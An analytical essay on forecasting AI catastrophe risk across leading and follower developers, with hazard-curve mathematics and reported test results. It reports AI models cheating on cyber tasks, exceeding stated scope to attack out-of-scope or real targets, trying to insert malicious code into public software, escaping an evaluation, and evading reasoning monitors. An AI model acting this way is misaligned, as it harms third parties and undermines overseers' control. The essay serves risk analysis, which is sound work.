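Developers also improve their safeguards, which can flatten the curve or reverse it. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection varied between companies.

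OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a similar improvement. In a set of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Sol therefore complied with 41 percent of the requests, almost five times Astra's 8.5 percent.

The newer model, Astra, also did better on OpenAI's tests of whether it stays within its instructions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's own figures. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's checks flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also says that Astra breaks restrictions less often, but adds that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to try. A model that misbehaves half as often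 may not be safer if its developer catches a smaller share of the misbehaviour.

Outside evidence on misbehaviour doesn't show a simple rise with capability either. AISI tested five models for cheating on cyber tasks, which meant using shortcuts or forbidden actions instead of solving the task as intended. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of runs, and the more capable Mythos Preview in 7.8. The difference between the two companies is larger than any trend within either, which suggests that a developer's training methods affect the rate at least as much as its models' capability.

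A follower has a further advantage. By the time it reaches a dangerous level, researchers may know more about how to make such systems safe. A forecaster can include this by letting the hazard depend on time as well as capability:

h(c, t) = f(c) × 2^(−t / k)

Here f(c) is the hazard for the first system to reach capability c, t is the number of months since that system reached it, and k is the number of months safety progress takes to halve the hazard at a fixed capability level. If k is 12, a follower 4.3 months behind reaches the leader's level with 78 percent of the leader's hazard at that level, and a follower two years behind reaches it with 25 percent. So unless safety research moves very fast, it lowers the hazard much more for followers that are years behind than for those a few months behind.

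The follower also has to learn of the new methods and be willing to use them, and the methods have to work on its kind of system. It is uncertain whether they work on open-weight models. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training by users might undo it.

### Misuse and loss of control may follow different curves

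Misuse requires only a system capable enough for the purpose, so that threshold is a natural place to start. Above it, additional capability may matter little compared with how many people can use the model and how strong its safeguards are. If Sol and Astra could both carry out the same attack, Sol would be the easier choice for an attacker because it complies more often. An open-weight model of equal ability would be easier still, because its users can remove the safeguards.

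With loss of control, extra capability probably keeps adding danger up to a higher level than it does with misuse, because the system has to get past people who are trying to stop it. All of Redwood's mechanisms apply, and a small advantage over the defenders could decide whether an escape succeeds. An exponential curve, or a threshold at a very high level of capability, seems more plausible here, and either would make the leader more important. So a forecaster who uses one curve for both kinds of catastrophe will probably give the followers too little weight in misuse or too much in loss of control.

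The misuse threshold can also move, because attackers need a better model to get in as organisations repair weaknesses in their networks. AISI found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November, though it could take longer because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. If defenders had fixed their systems by then, the equivalent would be less dangerous on arrival than Mythos Preview was in April. Otherwise, it would be just as dangerous.

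### What tests show about steepness

Most of the evidence comes from simulated cyberattacks. AISI built a network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

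In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview completed 22 and finished three times. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) and reports that it finished six times. GPT-5.5, from a rival company, finished three times within weeks of Mythos Preview's first result.

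How steep this rise looks depends strongly on the measure. From Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview, average progress rose by 38 percent, while the number of complete attacks went from none to three. This kind of gap is generally found when an attack requires a long chain of steps. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 percent of steps to finish three times in ten, and at 98.4 percent to finish six times in ten. So a small improvement at each step can double the rate of complete attacks. However, with only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck.

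AISI's later simulation, Zero Energy, shows a much sharper jump. Its network has stronger defences and no planted route for the attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra is only four points above Sol on the general Epoch index, or about three and a half months of progress, so the curve for this task is nearly a threshold.

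The two newer models both always succeed, but they differ in speed and cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The jump from Sol to Astra looks smaller across a wider range of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests in which the models tried to attack real, current software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top difficulty tier.

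If there are many routes to a catastrophe and each needs a different level of ability, the total hazard rises gradually with capability, even when every route has a sharp threshold. If all the routes depend on one shared ability, such as working for days without help, the total could jump as the Zero Energy results did. It isn't clear which case is closer to the truth, and how much the leading system matters depends heavily on the answer.

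These tests measure what models can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI also measured how often they attack without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a security exercise in which some targets were out of scope. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. The exercise was simulated, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

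If a 4.6-fold increase over four index points is treated as a hazard curve, the hazard would double about every 1.8 points, which is faster than in the steepest exponential curve in the table above. But an attack counts only if the model both attempts it and succeeds, so the increase could come from greater ability with no change in willingness. Astra may also have detected that its environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. In OpenAI's own tests, which cover a much larger number of ordinary tasks, Astra misbehaved less than Sol. Both findings could be correct if newer models break the rules less often but do more when they break them.

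The evidence on biology is thinner. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and its chance of success on a typical task, estimated from the combined results, was 1.4 times that of the internet-only group, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

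This result is evidence against a large danger from novices using the models of mid-2025, and it is in some tension with DSIT's statement that AI was already helping non-experts with laboratory work previously beyond them. It provides little evidence about how steeply danger rises with capability, because the trial did not compare weaker models with stronger ones. The Epoch frontier has also risen by more than 15 points since then. If the danger of misuse jumps at some threshold of capability, models could have crossed it without any trial detecting it.

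None of these studies measures the hazard of a catastrophe. For misuse, the hazard is roughly a product of several factors:

hazard = attempts per month × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the attack works × chance that a working attack becomes a catastrophe

The cyber tests estimate only the chance that an attack works, and they do so on artificial networks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were there to respond. In Zero Energy, a configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

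The hazard rises as steeply as one of its factors only if the other factors stay the same. If the leading system's attacks work five times as often as another system's, but its safeguards fail a fifth as often, the two systems are equally dangerous.

Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against a very high hazard, but not against a moderate one. If the hazard were 1 percent a month, there would be a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe in five months.

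### What the 2026 incidents add

In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached outside organisations during security tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) links incidents at all four to tests run by Irregular. Google's incident took place in May, when OpenAI led the Epoch index, so it did not involve the top released model, although Google may have been testing an unreleased one. Meta's best model was about six months behind the leader in September.

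These incidents seem to rule out the strongest form of leader dominance, in which only the leading system is capable enough to do unintended harm outside its test. If they were a fair sample of the danger, a forecaster who modelled only the leading system would miss much of it.

However, the four incidents are not independent, because a single fault in Irregular's testing environment connected the models to the internet. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* quotes Irregular's statement that Google's case had the "same issue" as those already reported. The intrusions also required little skill. OpenAI (2026) states that its model got into a real website, which it mistook for part of the exercise, through a basic weakness and without a sophisticated escape. Any system above a fairly low level of capability could probably have done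 the same. Both the proportional and the exponential curve are consistent with this, so the incidents barely help to choose between them.

More serious incidents mostly involved the leading developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's own evaluations and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That case did not involve Irregular.

A separate incident at AISI in the same month is more informative because AISI published the number of runs. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations in 122 runs of seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into public software, and a human reviewer stopped it.

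This is some evidence for a steep curve, but it is weaker than the counts alone make it look. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' cyber filters, which developers would generally keep on for the public. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible unless it went beyond its limits.

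Systems from different developers also behaved differently after getting out. Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases before doing further damage, while ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude did not stop when it identified the companies as real. The difference may reflect training or circumstances more than capability.

Any count of incidents by developer is unreliable because companies disclose them unevenly. Google confirmed its incident only after a newspaper had reported it, and said that it had not needed to announce it because its safety checks had worked. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse. Other developers may have had incidents that they did not notice or report, or may have run fewer tests of this kind. Even a complete list of incidents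 would not give a company's incident rate without the number of tests it ran.

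## Adding up the risk across systems at one moment

A forecaster can estimate the total risk on a single date by using a curve to convert each system's capability gap into a monthly hazard, then adding up the hazards. If the hazards are small and the systems fail independently, the sum is very close to the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe that month. Each system's share of the sum is the chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, starts with that system.

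### The leader's share

Suppose the hazard doubles with every d months of progress. A system that trails the leader by some lag then has 2^(−lag/d) times the leader's hazard, and dividing the leader's hazard by the total gives:

leader's share = 1 / Σ 2^(−lag/d)

The sum covers every system, including the leader, which contributes 1 because its lag is zero. The leader's hazard cancels out, so the forecaster needs to know how quickly danger grows with progress but not how dangerous any system is in absolute terms.

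The table applies the formula to five systems with lags of 0, 1.5, 3, 4 and 7 months. Each lag column gives that system's hazard as a multiple of the leader's.

| Hazard doubles every | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Total | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.16 | 32% |
| 1 month | 1 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.55 | 65% |
| Half a month | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 1.14 | 87% |

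Two people could agree on every measured lag and still disagree about whether the leader dominates, because the answer also depends on how quickly the hazard doubles. With these lags, the followers together are about twice as dangerous as the leader if the hazard doubles every four months, and a forecaster can almost ignore them if it doubles every half month. The leader has half of the total hazard when the doubling time is about 1.6 months. Only the ratio of lag to doubling time matters, so overestimating all the lags by a factor of two distorts the leader's share exactly as much as halving the doubling time d.

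Among the eight developers in Epoch's September table, the leader, Anthropic, accounts for 23 percent of the total hazard if hazard doubles every five index points and 40 percent if it doubles every two. Anthropic has no majority even on the steeper curve because OpenAI was only 0.8 points behind. Together the two companies account for 71 percent on that curve, so a forecaster who believes in it could cover most of the hazard by considering only those two.

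A forecaster who is uncertain about d should calculate the leader's share of the risk from the average total hazard. Suppose the leader's hazard is 1 percent a month, and the forecaster gives even odds to doubling times of four months and half a month. The total hazard is about 3.2 percent a month in the first case and 1.1 percent in the second, for an average of about 2.2 percent. The leader's 1 percent is 46 percent of the unrounded average. Averaging the two shares in the table instead gives 60 percent, which is too high because it weights the cases equally even though a catastrophe is almost three times as likely in the four-month case, where the followers add more risk.

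### Estimating the lead from the shape of the field

Nobody can list the systems that will exist in a future year and how far each will trail the leader, but a forecaster may still expect a general pattern, such as a few developers being far ahead of the rest. The simplest way to use such an expectation is to treat each developer's capability as an independent random draw from one distribution. The upper tail of that distribution, meaning how quickly very high capability becomes rare, then determines how far ahead the best draw tends to be.

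A doctoral thesis, *Extreme value statistics of strongly correlated systems* (2019), gives an exact formula for the gaps between successive draws. For the gap between first and second among n developers, it reduces to:

P(lead ≤ δ) = n(n − 1) ∫ p(x) [ ∫ p(y) F(y)^(n−2) dy ] dx, with y running from x − δ to x

Here p is the density of the distribution and F(y) is the chance that a single draw falls below y. The leader is at x, the runner-up is at y, which is at most δ below x, and the other n − 2 developers are below y. The factor n(n − 1) counts the possible choices of leader and runner-up.

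The table gives the expected lead for three kinds of tail. The lead is measured in standard deviations for the normal distribution, in multiples of the scale for the exponential, and in multiples of the lowest possible level for the power law, so the numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Distribution of capability | 5 developers | 10 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
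| Normal | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

A normal tail thins out faster and faster, so new entrants tend to fill in the space just below the leader. As the field grows, even the largest gap between neighbours shrinks to zero, a standard result that *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) proves. With a power law of exponent 2, doubling the capability level cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter at any height. A larger field is then likely to have a more extreme leader, whose expected lead is always half its expected level. If capability has a hard ceiling, the expected lead shrinks as the field grows. For developers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be 1/(n + 1), or 0.17 for five developers and 0.01 for a hundred. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2014) reviews the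 general theory, which has one class for power laws, another for distributions with such a ceiling, and a third between them that contains the normal and the exponential.

The exponential tail is the dividing case. If its scale is b, the chance of exceeding a level falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time the level rises by b points, and the expected lead is b however many developers there are. As *The location of the largest exponential spacing and Euler's generalized pentagonal numbers* (2026) explains, the gaps between successive developers behave like independent exponential variables with increasing rates. From the top down, the gaps average b, b/2, b/3 and so on, so developers are typically closer together further down the ranking.

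That paper also shows that the largest gap stays near the top even in a very large field. With five developers, the same representation puts it directly behind the leader about 55 percent of the time. In the other 45 percent, the largest gap falls below a leading group of two or more developers, much like Anthropic and OpenAI in September. A big gap somewhere in the field is therefore weak evidence for a single dominant system.

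The shape of the tail also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability has an exponential tail on the Epoch index, the length of task that systems can complete has a power-law tail, because task length doubles about every five points. Hazard may also grow exponentially with capability, and how it grows determines whether the leader can dominate a large field.

### When one hazard outweighs the rest

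Suppose capability C has an exponential upper tail with scale b, starting from a level c₀, and the hazard h grows exponentially with capability at rate k:

P(C > c) = e^(−(c − c₀)/b)

h = h₀ × e^(k(C − c₀))

The hazard exceeds some value x exactly when capability exceeds c₀ + ln(x/h₀)/k. Putting that level into the equation for capability gives the distribution of hazards:

P(h > x) = (x/h₀)^(−1/(kb))

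This is a power law with exponent 1/(kb). The rate k is 0.69 divided by the number of points it takes the hazard to double. A typical lead of b points multiplies the hazard by e^(kb), or about 7.4 if kb is 2.

*The influence of the maximum term* (Darling, 1952) proved that when many such values come from a distribution with an extremely heavy tail, the largest makes up nearly all of their sum. The expected ratio of the sum to its largest term approaches 1 as the number of terms grows. The result applies to tails where the chance of exceeding x and the chance of exceeding any constant multiple of x become nearly equal as x grows. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + ln x), it is 4.2 percent for ten billion and still 3.8 percent for a hundred billion. Hazards have a tail of this kind if capability follows a power law and hazard grows exponentially with capability.

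An exponential capability tail gives an intermediate case. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, credits Bingham and Teugels with the result that when the exponent α is between 0 and 1, the expected ratio of the sum to the largest term approaches 1/(1 − α). If kb = 2, α is one half, so in a large field the total hazard averages twice the leader's. The leader's average share is then about 63 percent, according to Nguyen's formula for the distribution of the ratio. This is more than one half because the average of a reciprocal is higher than the reciprocal of the average. Nguyen also proves that the largest term contributes less as α rises. When α is above 1, which means kb is below 1, the leader's share shrinks towards zero as the field grows.

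So the leader keeps a substantial share of the hazard in a large field only if kb exceeds 1. The same threshold appears in physics. *Exponential Random Energy Model* (Jana, 2005) analyses a system with a huge number of possible states, each with a random energy, where lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the most favourable states. If the energies have exponential tails of scale 1, a few states keep a lasting share of the probability when the inverse temperature, which corresponds to k, is above 1. Below 1, the probability spreads over so many states that none does.

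These are results about very large fields, and there may be only five or ten serious developers. The calculation for a finite field gives the expected total hazard as a multiple of the leader's:

| kb | 5 developers | 10 developers | 100 developers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 16.7 | none |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.33 |

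With five developers, the total hazard falls smoothly from about three times the leader's hazard to less than twice as kb passes 1. With a hundred developers, the same change in kb takes the leader's share of the total from minor to about half. The threshold at kb = 1 is therefore most useful for questions about large numbers of systems, such as all the companies and groups that might build or modify an advanced model.

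Epoch's September table allows a rough estimate of kb for the real field. For an exponential tail, the average amount by which the top seven developers exceed the eighth estimates b, giving 2.9 points. kb is then about 0.4 if the hazard doubles every five points and almost exactly 1 if it doubles every two. An estimate from seven developers has a standard error of more than a third, so the critical doubling distance could easily be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.7 points. Nobody can tell from this evidence which side of the threshold the field is on.

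If capability is normally distributed, the threshold rises with the number of developers, so a hazard curve steep enough for the leader to dominate a small field may be too shallow for a large one. Jana's result for the normal case, adapted to this setting, requires k times the standard deviation to exceed √(2 ln n), which is 1.8 for five developers and 3.0 for a hundred. Data on a handful of developers cannot distinguish a normal tail from an exponential one, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the leader's share to a much larger field.

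Real developers are also not independent draws, because knowledge spreads between them and they buy the same chips. A breakthrough that everyone adopts at once, and that raises every system by the same number of points, leaves the gaps unchanged and so doesn't affect the leader's share of the risk. Copying from the leader narrows its lead and packs the field more tightly than independent draws would. Advantages that build on themselves widen the gaps, for instance when a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Rankings also persist from month to month, since the companies at the top are mostly the ones that were near the top the year before. Measured lags, where they exist, are therefore much better evidence than an assumed distribution.

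### Copies, access and safeguards

The calculation so far treats each system as a single source of danger that depends only on capability. In practice, one developer may run a thousand copies of its model and another a million, and their users and safeguards differ too. A forecaster can include these differences as multipliers:

system's hazard = hazard at its capability × copies × access × chance that safeguards fail

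Each multiplier is relative to the leader, so a follower with twice as many copies as the leader gets a multiplier of 2. If ten followers each have a tenth of the leader's hazard after all adjustments, their combined hazard equals the leader's, and the leader's share of the total falls to 50 percent. A single follower that is a tenth as dangerous per copy also matches the leader if it runs ten times as many copies under the same conditions.

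The lead a multiplier can offset depends on how fast the hazard grows with progress. A tenfold difference in copies or access equals 3.3 doublings of the hazard. If the hazard doubles every four months, that difference offsets more than thirteen months of progress, and differences in deployment can easily matter more than differences in capability. If the hazard doubles every half month, it offsets only seven weeks.

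In the earlier five-system example, with the hazard doubling every month, the system four months behind might be an open-weight model whose wider access and missing safeguards multiply its hazard by 20. Its hazard would then rise from 0.06 to 1.25 times the leader's. It would become the largest source of danger, with 46 percent of the total, and the leader's share would drop from 65 to 37 percent.

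The multiplier for misuse depends on who can access the model, while the multiplier for loss of control depends more on how many copies run on the developer's own computers, what permissions they have, and how closely they are supervised. A leading developer that keeps its best model in-house and has it do most of the company's research may have a low multiplier for misuse and a very high one for loss of control.

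Multiplying by the number of copies also assumes that each copy adds its own chance of failure. That is plausible if rare situations trigger the failure and different copies meet different situations. In that case, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per copy, a thousand copies have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. But if every copy would fail under the same condition, such as an instruction that reaches all of them on the same day, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 regardless of the number of copies. All the copies would then fail at once, which would be harder to contain.

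Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make the pathogen. They cite an estimate of 30,000 such people and expect AI assistants to raise the number by orders of magnitude. If each of these people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a pandemic, the total risk would be 0.3 percent a year. With ten times as many people, it would be 3 percent.

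The weak point is the assumption that newcomers resemble the people who already have the skills. Newcomers may be more likely to want to do harm, since they haven't had years of training and supervision, or more likely to fail in the laboratory, as the trial with novices using mid-2025 models suggests. The number of people who can download a model is an even worse measure, because most of them have neither the intention nor the equipment.

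Adding up misuse hazards model by model can also count the same attackers more than once. Each attacker will generally use the most helpful model they can access, so a second model of equal ability gives them little extra help. It is better to add up hazards attacker by attacker, using each one's chance of success with that model.

Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers. Ninety can use only an open-weight model, which gives each a 2 percent chance of success. The other ten can also use the leader's model, which gives each a 10 percent chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 1.8 with the open model and 1 with the leader's, so the leader's model is involved in 36 percent of them. Removing it would lower the total by only 29 percent, from 2.8 to 2, because those ten attackers would use the open model instead. Adding a second, equally good open model would not change the total.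 Removing only one of the open models would then not change it either, even though open models account for most of the successful attacks.

An easy way to check for this kind of error is to enter one developer's model twice under different names. If the estimated misuse risk rises even though nobody has gained access to anything new, the method counts attackers more than once.

### Weakest links and best shots

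Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compares rules for how individual contributions combine to supply a public good, something that benefits everybody whether or not they helped provide it. Under summation, the contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest, as when a community needs a single success and anyone might achieve it.

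Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety may depend on the lowest point, and if the city has several walls, it may depend only on the highest one. The paper shows that when effort is more burdensome for some people than for others, larger groups are more reliable under the total-effort rule. They are less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome.

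Safeguards against misuse mostly follow the weakest-link rule. If four developers' models comply with 1 percent of dangerous requests and a fifth complies with 40 percent, the average is about 9 percent, but an attacker who tries all five gets help 42 percent of the time. If the fifth developer publishes its model's parameters, that figure rises to nearly 100 percent and the other four developers' precautions barely matter.

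However, a model's safeguards matter only if the model is capable enough for the attack. As long as the leader's model is the only one above the misuse threshold, the leader's safeguards determine the risk. Once several followers cross the threshold, the risk depends on the least careful developer above it, and a large group is likely to include at least one careless developer. If each developer's rate of compliance with dangerous requests is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 percent, the highest rate averages 10 percent with one developer, 17 percent with five and 18 percent with ten.

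Loss-of-control risk is closer to summation. Each system that could escape adds its own hazard, and one developer's precautions don't stop another's system from escaping. If hazard rises steeply with capability, the sum is almost equal to its largest term, which is usually the leading system's. The most capable system may then also be the weakest link, since it is the hardest to contain. The best-shot rule would apply only if one developer's safe system could protect everyone from the other systems.

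The rules also affect how much effort people make. Hirshleifer finds that people provide too little of a public good under summation, and that the weakest-link rule makes this problem milder while the best-shot rule makes it worse. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found, as expected, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. These results are only mildly encouraging for AI misuse. In Varian's model, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of a weakest-link system, and a developer that profits from publishing a dangerous model while others bear most of the harm has a very low ratio.

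A developer doesn't have to be selfish or careless to become the weakest link. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants the best for everyone and any member can take some action alone. Each estimates the value of the action with an independent error. If the action is actually harmful and each member has probability p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is:

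P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their cases, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then makes the mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one member makes it is about 50 percent in a group of four and 58 percent in a group of five. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a research team that publishes a model with biological capabilities because it alone believes the benefits outweigh the risks.

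For such decisions, the spread of capabilities determines N, the number of developers whose model is dangerous enough for its release to be a serious mistake. If the leader is far ahead, only it has such a model, and the chance of release in this example is 16 percent. If five developers are close together, all five have one, and the chance that at least one is released rises to 58 percent, even though each developer is as careful as before. The increase is smaller if the developers rely on the same safety tests, because their errors are no longer independent.

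Members of the group can compensate by acting only when the benefits look large. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with four members, and under particular assumptions about the range of possible values, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of about 1 instead of 0. In the example, this lowers the chance of a harmful action from 50 percent to about 9 percent. They also propose that people in this position defer more to the group.

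*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support this principle. That is a fair criticism of the remedy, since the group is sometimes wrong and the lone dissenter right. It is a weaker objection to the arithmetic, which applies whenever an action really is harmful. If publishing a model would do more good than harm, having many developers helps, because a few overcautious ones cannot prevent the release.

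The curse fits misuse best because publishing a model is a deliberate act. Losing control of a system is not deliberate, but the curse still applies because developers decide whether a system is safe enough to train further or to give more access. When there are many developers, the most optimistic of them will go ahead first.

### Failures with a shared cause

Adding hazards assumes that the systems fail independently. In the opening example of five developers with a 10 percent risk each, the total risk is 41 percent if they fail independently, but 10 percent if all five always fail together. It is 50 percent if no two can fail in the same circumstances, for instance because each developer relies on a different assumption and at most one of these assumptions can be wrong.

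A simple way to represent cases in between is to split each system's risk into a shared part s, which makes all the systems fail at once, and a separate part q:

total risk = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q)^n

If the shared risk s is 5 percent, the separate risk q has to be about 5.3 percent for each system's risk to remain at 10 percent, and the total risk across five systems is 27.5 percent. Adding developers raises the total only through the separate risk, because the shared risk counts once however many systems there are.

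Often the systems share a difficulty that makes failure more likely without making it certain. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case each system independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, and that otherwise none fails. Each system's risk is still 10 percent, but the chance that at least one of five fails is 19 percent. If control is hard, going from one system to five raises the chance of at least one failure from 50 to 97 percent. If the leader comes through safely, the chance that control is hard falls from 20 to 11 percent, and each follower's risk falls from 10 to 5.6 percent.

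Similar training methods are a good reason to expect some shared failures. The leading developers build similar kinds of models, train them on much of the same text and reward them for success on similar tasks. If this training produces a hidden flaw in one company's system, it may well produce the same flaw in the others. In the UK AI Security Institute's cheating tests, all five models, from two companies, cheated at broadly similar rates, which suggests a shared tendency of this kind.

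To learn whether models with similar failure rates fail in the same situations, a tester has to give them the same tasks and count how often they fail together. Two models that each fail on 10 percent of tasks will both fail on 1 percent if their failures are independent, and on 10 percent if they have the same weaknesses. A forecaster who has only the separate rates has to guess the joint rate, which is the most important number. Even joint results on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to a catastrophe, which could come from a flaw that no test has triggered.

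Shared infrastructure can link systems as effectively as shared training. For example, Irregular's faulty test environment affected models from four companies, regardless of how each company had trained its models.

Systems that share a flaw may still fail at different times. If the flaw becomes dangerous only above a certain level of capability, the leader will reach that level first and the followers months later. If the leader's failure is survivable, the followers' developers have a chance to correct the flaw before it affects their systems. But if the leader's failure is a catastrophe, the followers' later failures no longer affect the total risk, so a forecast based only on the leader is about right.

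That forecast can still be misleading about what would reduce the risk. If all five systems share a flaw that has a 10 percent chance of making them fail together, fixing only the leader's system leaves the total risk at 10 percent, because the other four still have the flaw. The total falls only if the followers adopt the fix too.

Whether developers should all use the same safety method therefore depends on how their results combine. If any single failure is a catastrophe, five developers using separate methods, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing, would be safer sharing one method, even one with a 15 percent chance of failing everywhere at once. If a single success is enough to protect everyone, separate methods are safer. All five would fail in only one case in 100,000, while a single shared method with the same failure rate as each of them would fail in one case in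 ten.

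## Projecting the lead through a takeoff

The calculation for a single date becomes outdated as the developers make progress. To extend it through a takeoff, a forecaster has to project how far apart the developers will be as AI does more and more of the research.

### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, the leader's speed depends on its computing power and on how good its current AI is at research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it has eight times as much by the end. Returns diminish, and eight times the computing power makes research only 2.8 times as fast. Over the same period, the leader's models become ten times as productive at research. Together, these changes mean that the leader finishes the takeoff moving 28 times as fast as it started. Its score on the capability index is then:

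score after t months = −log₁₀(1 − (2^(t/12) − 1) / 2.03)

The table uses this formula to compare the leader with followers that stay exactly three or six months behind. Under the formula, a system covers the second half of the index in only about three months. A negative score means a follower's own takeoff has not begun.

| Month | Leader | Three months behind | Gap | Six months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
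| 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

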